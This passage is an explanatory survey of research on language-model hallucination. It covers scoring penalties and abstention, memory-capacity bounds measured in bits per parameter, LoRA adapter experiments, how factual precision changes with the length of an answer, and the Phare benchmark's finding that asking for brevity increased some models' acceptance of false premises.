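A very small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. In the SimpleQA figures from the first section, o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declines to answer more often, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points.

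The penalty also determines the best point on the memory frontier. Suppose the model with 4.6 nats per fact judges 100 false claims for each true one, earning a point for every true claim it accepts and losing L points for every false one. If L = 0, it should aim for full recall. If L = 1, full recall earns nothing on average because the model accepts about one false claim for each true one. The best recall is then about 74%. If L = 9, the best recall is about 55%.

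### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in several school and university entrance exams. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, an approach they call an open rubric. For example, a question might end with a note that right answers earn one point and wrong answers lose one, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. They want to add such notes to existing benchmarks because developers pay less attention to separate hallucination tests.

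One model can do best at every penalty for wrong answers if the question includes the penalty, because the model can guess when there is no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. Otherwise, it has to guess how cautious to be, and no single level of caution is best for every penalty.

Kalai and colleagues tried this with four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA in February 2026. They compared plain answers with a simple check. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. In the table, each cell gives the average score without the check and then with it:

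| Model | Rubric not stated, no penalty | Rubric not stated, penalty 1 | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

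Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated rubric, it raises every score. However, the stated-rubric comparison in the "no penalty" column uses a different check, in which the model picks the better of its two answers because declining is pointless there. The small gains in that column therefore don't measure the effect of abstention.

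Without the check, all four models also scored higher when a penalty of one was stated, which suggests that they can adjust their caution to a stated penalty. But they didn't adjust enough at stated penalties of three and nine, where all four scored below zero without the check and would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that adapts well to open rubrics may still choose badly when to answer in ordinary use. A rubric can only help a model choose a better trade-off among those its training and memory allow, and it adds nothing to that memory.

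### An information budget for one answer

A confidence threshold works only if the model's confidence is reliable. In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026) propose deciding whether to answer based on the amount of information instead. They study a model that reads documents and makes a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether the documents support a claim.

Raising the probability a model gives an outcome from q to a justified p takes at least D(p‖q) of information, where D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a birth date within a century, going from a blind guess to 95% confidence takes 14.1 bits, almost as much as the 15.2 bits needed for complete certainty.

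Chlon and colleagues show the model the same documents in several different orders, because the order shouldn't affect the judgment but often does. For each order they record q, the probability that the model's output passes the yes-or-no test. They then compare two amounts:

- The required information is D(p*‖q_low), where p* is the target reliability and q_low is the lowest q for any order.
- The available information is the average of D(p_ref‖q) over all orders, where p_ref is a reference probability of passing the test, which comes from outside the model.

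The model answers if it has at least as much information available as it needs, and otherwise declines or looks for more evidence. For a target of 95%, it needs 1.994 nats if q_low is 10% and 3.519 nats if q_low is 2%. With 2.0 nats available, it should answer in the first case and decline in the second.

In a test on 528 items with a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B model, the rule declined 24% of the items, and the hallucination rate among the rest was between 0.0% and 0.7%. Chlon and colleagues had fixed the rule before the test, so it wasn't tuned to these items. But the hallucination rate counts only failures of the yes-or-no test, and 80.5% of the attempted answers were correct on the task itself.

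The rule depends on strong assumptions. The task must reduce to a yes-or-no test, the order of the evidence must not carry meaning, and p_ref must come from outside the model, such as from a database, software tests, or a checker with known error rates. Chlon and colleagues exclude free writing without such a checker, so the rule doesn't cover an ordinary biography.

The available information is also hard to interpret as a measure of evidence. If the reference is a known right answer, p_ref is 1 and the available information is the average of −ln q, which is larger when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 2% for every order, the available information is 3.91 nats. This exceeds the required 3.519, so the rule is to answer, even though the model almost certainly has the wrong answer. In one of Chlon and colleagues' experiments,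 each additional supporting passage lowered the available information by 0.375 nats while hallucinations became rarer.

The test used the right answers to calculate how much information was available. A deployed model would have those answers only if it had a checker, and a system with a perfect checker could often use the checker's verdict directly. The inequality is still a sound lower limit on the information that confidence requires, but the test is weak evidence that a model can use the rule to decide when to decline without outside help.

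### Vague answers as partial abstention

A model can give a vaguer answer instead of an exact one or none. OpenAI contrasts the bluff "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is less informative but more likely to be true. A season gives about 2 of the 8.5 bits in a birthday, so a model that names only the season in effect declines to give the other 6.5.

OpenAI's proposal extends to such answers. A model should give the most useful response in which it has at least confidence t, which OpenAI calls behavioral calibration. Suppose a model is 40% sure of the botanist's exact birthday, 85% sure of the month and 95% sure of the season. It should name the month if t is 75%, name the season if t is 90%, and decline to answer if t is 99%.

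If scores are to encourage this, they have to give credit for how much an answer says. With full credit for any true answer, a model could say that the botanist was born on some day of the year. With credit only for the exact date, the season would count as wrong or as a blank. One possible rule gives each true answer credit in proportion to its bits, so that the exact date earns 1 point, the month 0.42 and the season 0.23, and every false answer loses L points. The expected scores are then:

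| Penalty L | Exact date | Month | Season | "I don't know" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0 | Exact date |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0 | Month |
| 3 | −1.40 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0 | Season |
| 9 | −5.00 | −0.99 | −0.23 | 0 | "I don't know" |

As the penalty rises, the best answer becomes steadily vaguer until declining is best.

Whether a model can give a vague but true answer depends on how it stores the fact. The earlier model, which had five bits for a birthday, stored the remainder after dividing the day's number by 32. That leaves 11 or 12 possible dates, spaced about a month apart. An answer listing them all would be true, but hardly anyone would write one, and a model that picks one date will usually be wrong.

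The model could instead use its five bits to store which of 32 short stretches of the year contains the birthday. This also leaves 11 or 12 possible dates, but they are consecutive. Ordinary language has short phrases for such ranges, so the model can truthfully write "in mid-September".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper from OpenAI, uses a mathematical framework with only correct answers, errors and "I don't know", and describes this division as incomplete. It also notes that stating exact confidence can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". A model can also avoid bluffing by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking the user a question, but each of these gives the user less information than a correct exact answer would.

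### What retrieval changes

A model that can look facts up has a second memory outside its parameters, which its designers can make as exact as they like. An exact list of a million facts among 10^13 claims, at 24.7 bits per fact, would need only about 3 megabytes of disk space. A program could answer when a claim is on the list and decline otherwise, and it would recall every listed fact with no false positives.

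Guo and Li conclude that memory is then no longer the limiting factor, and they use this to explain why retrieval reduces hallucinations. The disk also stores the addresses, so the model doesn't have to remember which facts it knows. It only has to search for the fact and check whether the search succeeded.

As Wang and colleagues note, the difficulty then moves to retrieval and verification. The search may find a page about another botanist with the same name, the page may be wrong, or the model may misread it. In each case, the model can make a false claim even with unlimited storage. If the search finds nothing, the model can avoid a false claim by declining to answer, but it then omits the fact.

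Retrieval doesn't change the incentive to guess. OpenAI points out that the proof about accuracy scoring covers models that can search, because when the search fails, a guess is still more likely to earn a point than "I don't know". Search also does little for errors that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word given in the question.

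## Experiments that test the memory bounds in trained models

Researchers estimate B, a model's memory budget in bits, by training models on random or invented facts whose information content they know exactly, then working out how much the models have stored.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the employer's city. Everything except the employer's city is random, so storing one person, including the name, takes roughly 55 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy on the biographies to calculate the fewest bits it could have stored.

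In these experiments, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when training showed each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter when it showed each fact only 100 times. At the higher rate, a model with 10 million parameters can store the facts for about 360,000 of these people.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. But that rate applies to facts that appear 1,000 times in training text that contains only such facts. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the models' capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, to roughly 0.05 bits per parameter. Adding a marker at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2. B can therefore be tiny for rarely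 mentioned facts even in a large model, as Guo and Li suspected.

*How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2026) used random strings of tokens instead of biographies. A model can't compress a random string it hasn't seen, so every bit it saves in encoding one is a bit it has memorized. The paper estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, the same as in its 2025 version. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, in 100 training passes.

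### Small models and random strings

Guo and Li tested their prediction about confident errors on very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They picked 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as the facts and treated every other string as false. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new false strings, and the model gave every string a score between 0 and 1. The models had two layers and 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters (0.58, 1 or 2.18 per fact). An exact list of the facts would take about 58 bits per fact, far more than any of these models could hold.

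The trained models came close to the predicted pattern, in which all facts and some false strings get the same high score and all other false strings get zero. At every model size, as long as the facts' scores were close together, most false strings scored near zero but some scored as high as the facts. When training gave the facts little weight, the scores of both facts and false strings spread out, which the theory doesn't predict.

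Guo and Li also compared the divergence between the two sets of scores with the smallest divergence that allows the same average losses. In one run the divergence was 1.81 bits per fact, 12% above the minimum of 1.61. The pattern that achieves this minimum gives a third of all false strings the same score as the facts.

This comparison could not have refuted the lower bound. The minimum is taken over every pattern of scores with the same average losses, including the model's own, so a model can't fall below it. The 12% figure does show that ordinary training can get close to the optimum, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

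Giving facts more weight in training improved recall but made the models accept many more false strings. When facts had four times the weight, the divergence fell from 1.81 to 1.58 bits and the minimum fell from 1.61 to 1.31. At 1.31 bits, the optimal pattern gives 40% of false strings the same score as the facts, compared with a third at 1.61 bits. Guo and Li therefore recommend that training put more emphasis on rejecting false claims.

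They report that about 0.3% of the strings in their main experiment were true, but with strings of 15 letters the share would be practically zero. The discrepancy matters little, because the formula needs only that true strings be rare. When 30% of strings were true, the excess over the minimum rose to between 40% and 45%. The formula no longer measures memory at that share, because an exact list would take only 2.9 bits per fact, less than the measured divergence of 3.86.

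### Rules, facts and model size

Xu and colleagues tested whether learning rules leaves less room for facts. They trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on facts that link two entities by a relation, such as a person and that person's father. In the main experiments, the training data included all 24,704 atomic facts and a varying number of composite facts that followed from them. To measure errors at full recall, they set the cut-off at the lowest score of any true fact and counted how many of about 810 million false versions of the atomic facts scored at least as high.

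In one experiment with 4,096 rules, the share of composite facts in the training facts varied from 25% to 95%. Small and medium-sized models generally needed an intermediate share to keep errors on atomic facts low, so more composite facts could make a small model worse at atomic ones. Larger models were less sensitive to the share.

Another experiment varied the number of rules from which the composite facts followed (16, 256 or 6,400) and kept the numbers of atomic and composite facts fixed. Models of the same size generally accepted more false atomic claims with 6,400 rules than with fewer, and the difference was smaller for larger models.

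Both results fit a memory budget that rules and facts share, but other explanations are possible. When half of the training facts were composite, each rule had about 1,500 examples if there were 16 rules, but only about four if there were 6,400. The models may have failed to learn some of the 6,400 rules and memorized the composite facts one by one. The cut-off also depends on the single true fact that the model learned worst, so one bad score can add many errors to the count. Xu and colleagues call their evidence qualitative because they did not measure how many bits the models used for rules and how many for facts.

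### What an adapter can store

Tests on larger models usually rely on fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model. One method that takes little compute is to add a small set of new parameters, called a LoRA adapter, and train only those while the original parameters stay fixed. The number of new parameters is proportional to a setting called the rank.

Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to recognize 10,000 facts, which were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum, with no clear difference between random numbers and ISBNs. Guo and Li conclude that the model's existing knowledge sped up training but did not reduce the memory needed. This may not hold for other kinds of facts, because they gave the false ISBNs real prefixes and valid check digits, which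 left the model few patterns to use.

In one ISBN run, the scores had a divergence of 3.44 bits per fact. Even an optimal model with that much memory would give 9% of the false ISBNs the same score as the real ones.

The adapters stored 0.17 bits per trained parameter at rank 4 and 0.27 at rank 2, about a tenth as much per parameter as Guo and Li's small transformers. Halving the adapter's size reduced the total information stored by only about a fifth, so the number of parameters was probably not the main limit.

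Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, offer a likely explanation. They measured the capacity of adapters with random strings, as Morris and colleagues had done for whole models, and found that it depends heavily on which layers the adapter is on. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately, stored 2.27 bits per parameter. An adapter of about the same size on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions, stored 0.53 bits per parameter. Guo and Li had put their adapters only on attention layers.

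The amount of information an adapter stores also depends on its training time and rank. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, Tan and colleagues measured 14% to 34% less stored information after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. Raising the rank from 1 to 16 increased the stored information about 23-fold. An adapter's rank is therefore a poor measure of B unless everything else stays the same, and even then B isn't proportional to rank.

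### Adding facts to a fixed adapter

Wang and colleagues used rank as a stand-in for memory when they tested their bound on recall of seen facts, and they warn readers not to equate it with B. They invented names, assigned each a random digit from 0 to 9, and fine-tuned models to give the right digit for each name. Blind guessing is wrong 90% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the error rates on facts from the training data were:

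| Facts in training | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

As the bound predicts, errors rose with the number of facts and fell with the size of the adapter. Three other models at rank 16 followed the same pattern. With 8,192 facts, their error rates ranged from 29% for Qwen3-32B to 43% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Error rates for names not in the training data stayed near 90%, as they must when the answers are random.

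The K-answer formula implies that the rank-4 adapter held at least 4,960 bits when it got only 11.8% of 2,048 facts wrong. Its result on 28,672 facts requires no more than 56 bits. This drop could not happen if B were fixed and the adapter used it well, because the adapter could have ignored the additional facts. If each adapter had kept what it knew in the 8,192-fact test and guessed the other 20,480 answers, the error rates on 28,672 facts would have been 84%, 75% and 67% for ranks 4, 16 and 64. The measured rates were all higher.

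The adapters therefore made many errors that a lack of memory doesn't explain. New facts may have interfered with old ones, which Wang and colleagues mention as a possible cause of such overload. Training was also short. The models saw each fact 16 to 20 times, in two sentences repeated 8 to 10 times each, while Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 exposures to reach 2 bits per parameter.

The size of the adapters supports the same conclusion. Guo and Li's rank-4 adapter had 208,896 parameters, and one on the larger Qwen3-8B should have more. Even at 0.17 bits per parameter, 208,896 parameters could hold about 35,500 bits. Storing 8,192 ten-way facts exactly takes 27,200 bits, yet the rank-4 adapter got 70% of them wrong. These experiments support the general shape of the bound but provide little evidence about whether its values are right.

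### Rephrased questions and related facts

A model may also hold a fact and fail to use it. Wang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B about the same facts in different words:

| Facts in training | Direct question | Paraphrase | Relation reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.5% | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| 2,048 | 5.2% | 19.6% | 23.8% |
| 8,192 | 33.4% | 57.1% | 62.6% |
| 28,672 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

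With 512 facts, the model got only 3.5% of direct questions wrong, so it had stored nearly all the answers. The extra errors on reworded questions can't come from missing bits, because all three kinds of question draw on the same memory. A user who asks about the botanist in an unusual way could therefore get a wrong answer to a question the model would have answered correctly if it had been worded differently.

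Wang and colleagues also tested facts that follow from one another and found them easier to store, as the theory predicts. When 8,192 questions depended on 820 base facts, the error rate was 9%, compared with 45% for 8,192 unrelated facts. With 28,672 questions and 2,868 base facts, it was 56%, compared with 87% for unrelated facts.

But the theory also implies that only the number of base facts should matter if the model has already learned the rules. 2,868 base facts should then be easier than 8,192 unrelated ones, but the model's error rate was higher on them (56% against 45%). It probably had to use some of its capacity to learn how the answers were related, or it stored many of the answers separately.

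In a final test, Wang and colleagues put the facts in the prompt and asked about ones near the middle, using different wording from the text. Errors rose with the number of facts in the prompt, which fits their analogy between a crowded prompt and a limited memory.

### How the values could be tested

Testing the values would require measuring an adapter's capacity on random strings and using the result to predict its errors on new facts. For example, Tan and colleagues' rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 550,000 parameters and stored 2.53 bits per parameter, or 1.39 million bits in total. If it had to learn a million ten-way facts, it would have 1.39 bits per fact, and the bound would be an error rate of at least 32%. A much higher measured rate would show that training had used the memory inefficiently. A rate below 32% would mean that the capacity estimate was too low or that an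 assumption of the theorem didn't hold. The estimate could well be too low, because the adapter was still storing more when training stopped.

None of these experiments varied the length of the answers. Wang and colleagues, for instance, allowed at most four tokens for an answer that was a single digit. The results therefore can't show whether a model's precision falls over the course of a biography with 110 claims.

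## Experiments that vary the length of answers

To measure precision over a whole biography, researchers have to check every claim in it, which can mean a hundred checks or more. They mostly use language models to do this, and the models' errors can be as large as the effect of length.

### Counting and checking claims

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) is an automatic method that splits a text into atomic claims and compares each one with a Wikipedia page about the person, so it rejects true claims that appear only elsewhere. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The name is right, but it appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's, so FActScore marks the claim as unsupported. Splitting a text can also make a claim impossible to check,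 for example when the claim names the director of "the film" but the film's title was in another sentence.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, which addresses both problems. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, and checks each remaining claim with five Google searches. Zhao and colleagues found that this took 28 minutes and cost 49 cents per response.

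Wei and colleagues also proposed a score, F1@K, that combines precision with a simple form of recall. K is the number of true claims that counts as a full answer. If an answer makes S true claims and N false ones, its precision is S/(S + N) and its recall is S/K, or 1 if S exceeds K. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, which for S up to K simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (S + N + K).

The ranking of two answers can depend entirely on K. In the first section, the short biography of the botanist contained 10 true claims and one false one, and the long biography contained 66 true and 44 false. With K = 64, the short one scores 0.27 and the long one 0.75, but with K = 10, the short one scores 0.95 and the long one still 0.75.

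A high K also rewards guessing. Until an answer has K true claims, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current score. At K = 64, any added claim with more than a 13% chance of being true would raise the short biography's expected score. Precision rises only if the new claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer.

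Zhao and colleagues measure only precision, using a checker they built. It compares each claim with a Wikipedia page, then runs a single Google search for each claim that fails that check. They tested it on 786 claims that three people had also checked. It agreed with the majority of the three on 89% of claims, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore. It took about 7 minutes and cost about 7 cents per response.

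### The same people in 100 and in 500 words

For their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, for biographies of the 183 people in Min and colleagues' test. They changed only the requested length, from "around 100 words" to "around 500 words". Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. They repeated the test with 140 things other than people, such as the Hendra virus, and precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

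The average understates how much worse the added text is. If claims grow in proportion to words, and the long biography repeats what the short one contains, the precision of the other 400 words is

(500 × 90.5% − 100 × 94.5%) / 400 = 89.5%.

About one in ten of the claims added after the first 100 words is false, compared with one in eighteen within the first 100. The 500-word biography has five times as many claims as the 100-word one and almost nine times as many false claims. The estimate doesn't depend much on how many claims the text makes per word. If the long version had only three times as many claims as the short one, 88.5% of the added claims would be true. For subjects other than people, the same calculation gives 96.6%.

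The figure for 200 words allows the added text to be split in two, with accuracy of 89.9% in the second hundred words and 89.4% in the remaining three hundred. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped once, early on, and then hardly changed, whereas a model that states its most certain claims first should become less accurate with each new stretch of text. Single sentences in a related test show the same pattern, with 97.1% of claims true in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% in everything after the first.

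A likely reason is that a biography opens with the person's nationality and profession, which the model usually knows, and then proceeds by date or topic, an order that has little to do with the model's confidence. If so, the claims that a 200-word cap removes are nearly as accurate as those in the second hundred words it keeps. Only a much tighter cap would raise precision by more than a couple of points.

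Some of the measured decline in precision could come from the checker. The checker disagreed with the human majority on 11% of claims, while precision on biographies fell by only four points as length increased. This wouldn't matter if the checker were equally unreliable at every length, but longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, and a true detail counts as false if no web page in the search results mentions it. The precision figures don't show how much of the decline, if any, comes from the checker.

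### Earlier and later sentences

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, studied how factuality varies with a sentence's position in an answer, rather than with the requested length. They divided the sentences of each answer into fifths by position. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues' annotators had checked by hand, later sentences contained more unsupported claims and fewer supported ones. An automatic check of newer models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, also found the highest precision at the start.

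Two Mistral models had almost constant precision throughout their answers. The number of unsupported claims still rose considerably towards the end, so the later sentences must have contained more claims overall. A reader who only counted errors would therefore conclude that the answers became less reliable, even though precision barely changed.

Tu and colleagues also tested systems that retrieve documents before they answer. These were more accurate overall, but they too became less accurate towards the end, so access to the facts evidently doesn't remove the decline.

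A decline in accuracy over the course of an answer doesn't by itself mean that asking for shorter answers makes them better. A model could put its doubtful details at the end of every answer, however short. Asking for a shorter answer would then help only if the model dropped those details instead of trimming a little from every part.

Zhao and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues (2024) in which longer image descriptions did not lead to more hallucinations. A model describing an image can take its facts from the image, so it is less likely to run out of them than a model writing about an obscure person from memory.

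### Three explanations for the decline

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes of the decline in biographies. Early errors might lead to later ones, a long text might be hard for the model to continue accurately, or the model might run out of facts it can recall reliably.

One way to look for errors that spread is to mark each true claim 0 and each false claim 1, then calculate the correlation between the marks of claims k positions apart. This correlation was about 0.1 for neighboring claims and close to zero for claims farther apart. Results were similar for two other models, with neighboring-claim correlations of 0.10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B.

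Zhao and colleagues call the effect weak. At an error rate of 9.5%, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim is false 19% of the time after a false claim and 9% of the time after a true one. The risk doubles only for the next claim, so errors don't build up over the text. The calculation compares each claim with the average for its own response, so it can't detect a biography that is wrong throughout because the model has confused the botanist with her sister. It also doesn't show that errors are independent across responses.

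In a second test, they changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography, such as moving Harrison Ford's birthday from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and let GPT-4o continue from there. The precision of the first sentence fell from 97% to 83%. Precision was only half a point lower than before in the second sentence, and 0.4 points higher across all the text after the first sentence. But most claims in the altered sentences were still true, and a wrong birthday has few consequences for the rest of a life story. An error about someone's profession or identity might well do more damage.

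One experiment tested whether the length of earlier text affects precision by asking for two sections about a person. The first covered early life or personal life in 100 to 500 words, and the second covered the person's career in 200 words. Only the career section was scored. Its precision was 92.5% after about 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400. With personal life as the first topic, it rose slightly, from 92.5% to 92.8%. Writing more beforehand made little difference as long as the topic changed.

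To test the remaining explanation, facts exhaustion, they compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words split equally between two topics. They combined the results so that both versions covered the same topics with the same total number of words, and differed only in how much GPT-4o had to write about a topic in one go. Splitting the text raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. The last column of the table estimates the precision of the second 200 words on a topic, assuming the first 200 are as accurate as in the split version.

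| Topics | 400 words on one topic | 200 words on each of two topics | Second 200 words on a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.0% | 88.3% | 83.8% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.5% | 85.4% | 79.6% |

Within a topic, then, the second 200 words are about five points less accurate than the first 200. Precision may level off in ordinary biographies because GPT-4o can move on to someone's career when it runs out of facts about their childhood. It has to keep writing about one topic only if the user asks it to.

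Tu and colleagues found independent evidence that models are less sure of what they write later. They turned ChatGPT's claims into questions and asked it whether its own answers were right, first without and then with the option "None of the above". With this option, ChatGPT stopped approving many true claims, and did so more often for claims from later in the text. In some of the stronger models, however, these judgments changed little over the course of the text.

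One of Zhao and colleagues' examples fits the explanation less well. In 200 words, GPT-4o wrote that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, which is wrong. In 100 words, it had dated the appointment to February 2010. Since it had another date available, a lack of facts can't fully explain the error.

### The same facts asked alone and together

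A longer biography contains different facts as well as more of them, so comparing biographies of different lengths mixes two effects. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) kept the facts fixed in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. Their benchmark, SLAQ, has five questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most viewed pages in a sample and half from the least viewed. A model answers each question separately in one sentence, and also answers all five together in one longer response.

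The experiment covered 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Most got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in either format. All but the two smallest did better when asked one question at a time.

On about three quarters of the facts, a typical model was either right in both formats or, more often, wrong in both. On the remaining quarter, it was right in only one format, usually when it got the question alone. In those cases the model had the fact in memory but failed to produce it in the longer answer, much as the fine-tuned models in the previous section failed when the wording of a question changed.

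The estimate of a quarter is probably too high. A language model graded the answers, and it disagreed with a human grader on 8% of the short ones and 5% of the long ones. If these disagreements were all grading errors and independent of each other, a perfectly consistent model would appear inconsistent on 12% of the facts. Correcting for this reduces the estimate to about 17%.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also compared facts by their position in the longer request. Accuracy was 51% for the first fact and fell by about five points per position, to 30% for the fifth. They attribute this to the growing load of handling several requests at once. But the questions in each position were different, and the model that wrote them from a Wikipedia article may have started with the most prominent facts. Most of the models scored below 51% on questions asked alone, which is suspicious because being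 first in a list should not make a question easier. Shuffling the questions would show how much of the decline is due to position.

They further report a momentum effect, in which right answers make further right answers more likely and errors lead to more errors. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found almost no spread of errors. However, the same streaks would appear if some topics were simply easier than others. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, and no answer affects any other. The results are then close to those that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured:

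| Preceding answers | Measured accuracy on the next question | Accuracy if topics differ and answers are independent |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Four right in a row | 57% | 60% |
| One right | 45% | 50% |
| Three wrong in a row | 24% | 24% |

The streaks in SLAQ are weak evidence that one error causes the next, because a run of four right answers is mostly a sign of an easy topic, and half of the topics come from popular pages. Zhao and colleagues' method removes differences in difficulty between topics by comparing each claim with the average for its own response.

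The comparison between the two formats doesn't have this problem, because it uses the same questions for both. To see why the formats differ, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues took four of the models, switched off their parts one at a time, and recorded which parts each answer depended on. The sets of parts for the two formats overlapped more for facts that a model got right in both than for facts it got right in only one (0.32 against 0.27, where 1 means identical sets). The gap is small but consistent across several measures of similarity. It suggests that a model sometimes retrieves a fact differently when the fact is part of a longer answer.

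### When short answers are worse

In Phare, a benchmark from the French AI-testing company Giskard, 11 of 17 models answered less truthfully when Le Jeune and colleagues told them to be concise.

The test takes questions from satirical websites, including *The Onion* and its French and Spanish equivalents, and presents them to a model as serious. One question is which country will send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. One model accepted the premise and replied that Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement between the two governments. It also gave the plan a name.

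Each of the 17 models tested gave 430 responses under neutral instructions and 446 under instructions to answer "briefly", "in a few words" or in similar terms. Three of these models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then voted on whether each response passed, so they graded their own responses too. When a question assumes an invented event, a response passes if it rejects the premise or states that the model knows of no such event. When the question is reasonable and only the satirical answer is false, a response passes if it doesn't repeat that answer as fact, even if it is wrong in some other way. The score therefore measures gullibility rather than general accuracy.

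Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop, from passing 84% of the time under neutral instructions to 64% when it had to be brief. GPT-4o went from 74% to 63%. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant difference.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the drop to the length that a proper rebuttal requires. A model that must be brief can either give a short false answer or reject the question and seem unhelpful, and according to Dora it tends to give the false answer. This resembles the earlier case in which a false reply fits the limit but every adequate true reply is too long.

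But the limit in Phare left room for a truthful reply. "No such plan exists" has only four words and would have passed, as would "I don't know of one." Six models also had no significant drop, so brevity needn't make a model more likely to accept a false premise. A more likely explanation for the drop in the others is that a model responds to a request for a few words as if the user wanted a name or a number, and supplies one. Le Jeune and colleagues didn't test this. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the model may reject the question would be an easy way to do so.

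They also left out reasoning models, which could notice a false premise while reasoning even if the final answer has to be short. Yet reasoning doesn't seem to help much with this kind of question. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that reasoning models were better than other models at rejecting false claims that a user stated outright, but no better when the falsehood was hidden in a leading question. The newest flagship models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also weren't significantly more factually accurate than their predecessors from 18 months before.

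Phare has since grown to 71 models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, according to Giskard's July 2026 announcement, *Choosing safer LLMs*. The announcement contains no new results on brevity, so the 20-point figure still describes models from 2025 and earlier. It may be quite different for current ones.

### Why both results can be right

GPT-4o took part in both experiments. It made a larger share of false claims when Zhao and colleagues asked for more words, and it accepted more false premises when Le Jeune and colleagues asked for fewer. These results are compatible because the two experiments differ in almost everything except the model:

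| | Zhao and colleagues | Le Jeune and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Describe a real person or thing | Answer a question taken from satire |
| Lengths compared | 100 to 500 words | "Briefly" or "in a few words" against no limit |
| Kind of limit | A target to reach | A vague cap |
| Score | Share of claims that are true | Share of responses that don't fall for the satire |
| Likely use of extra words | Further details | A correction of the question |

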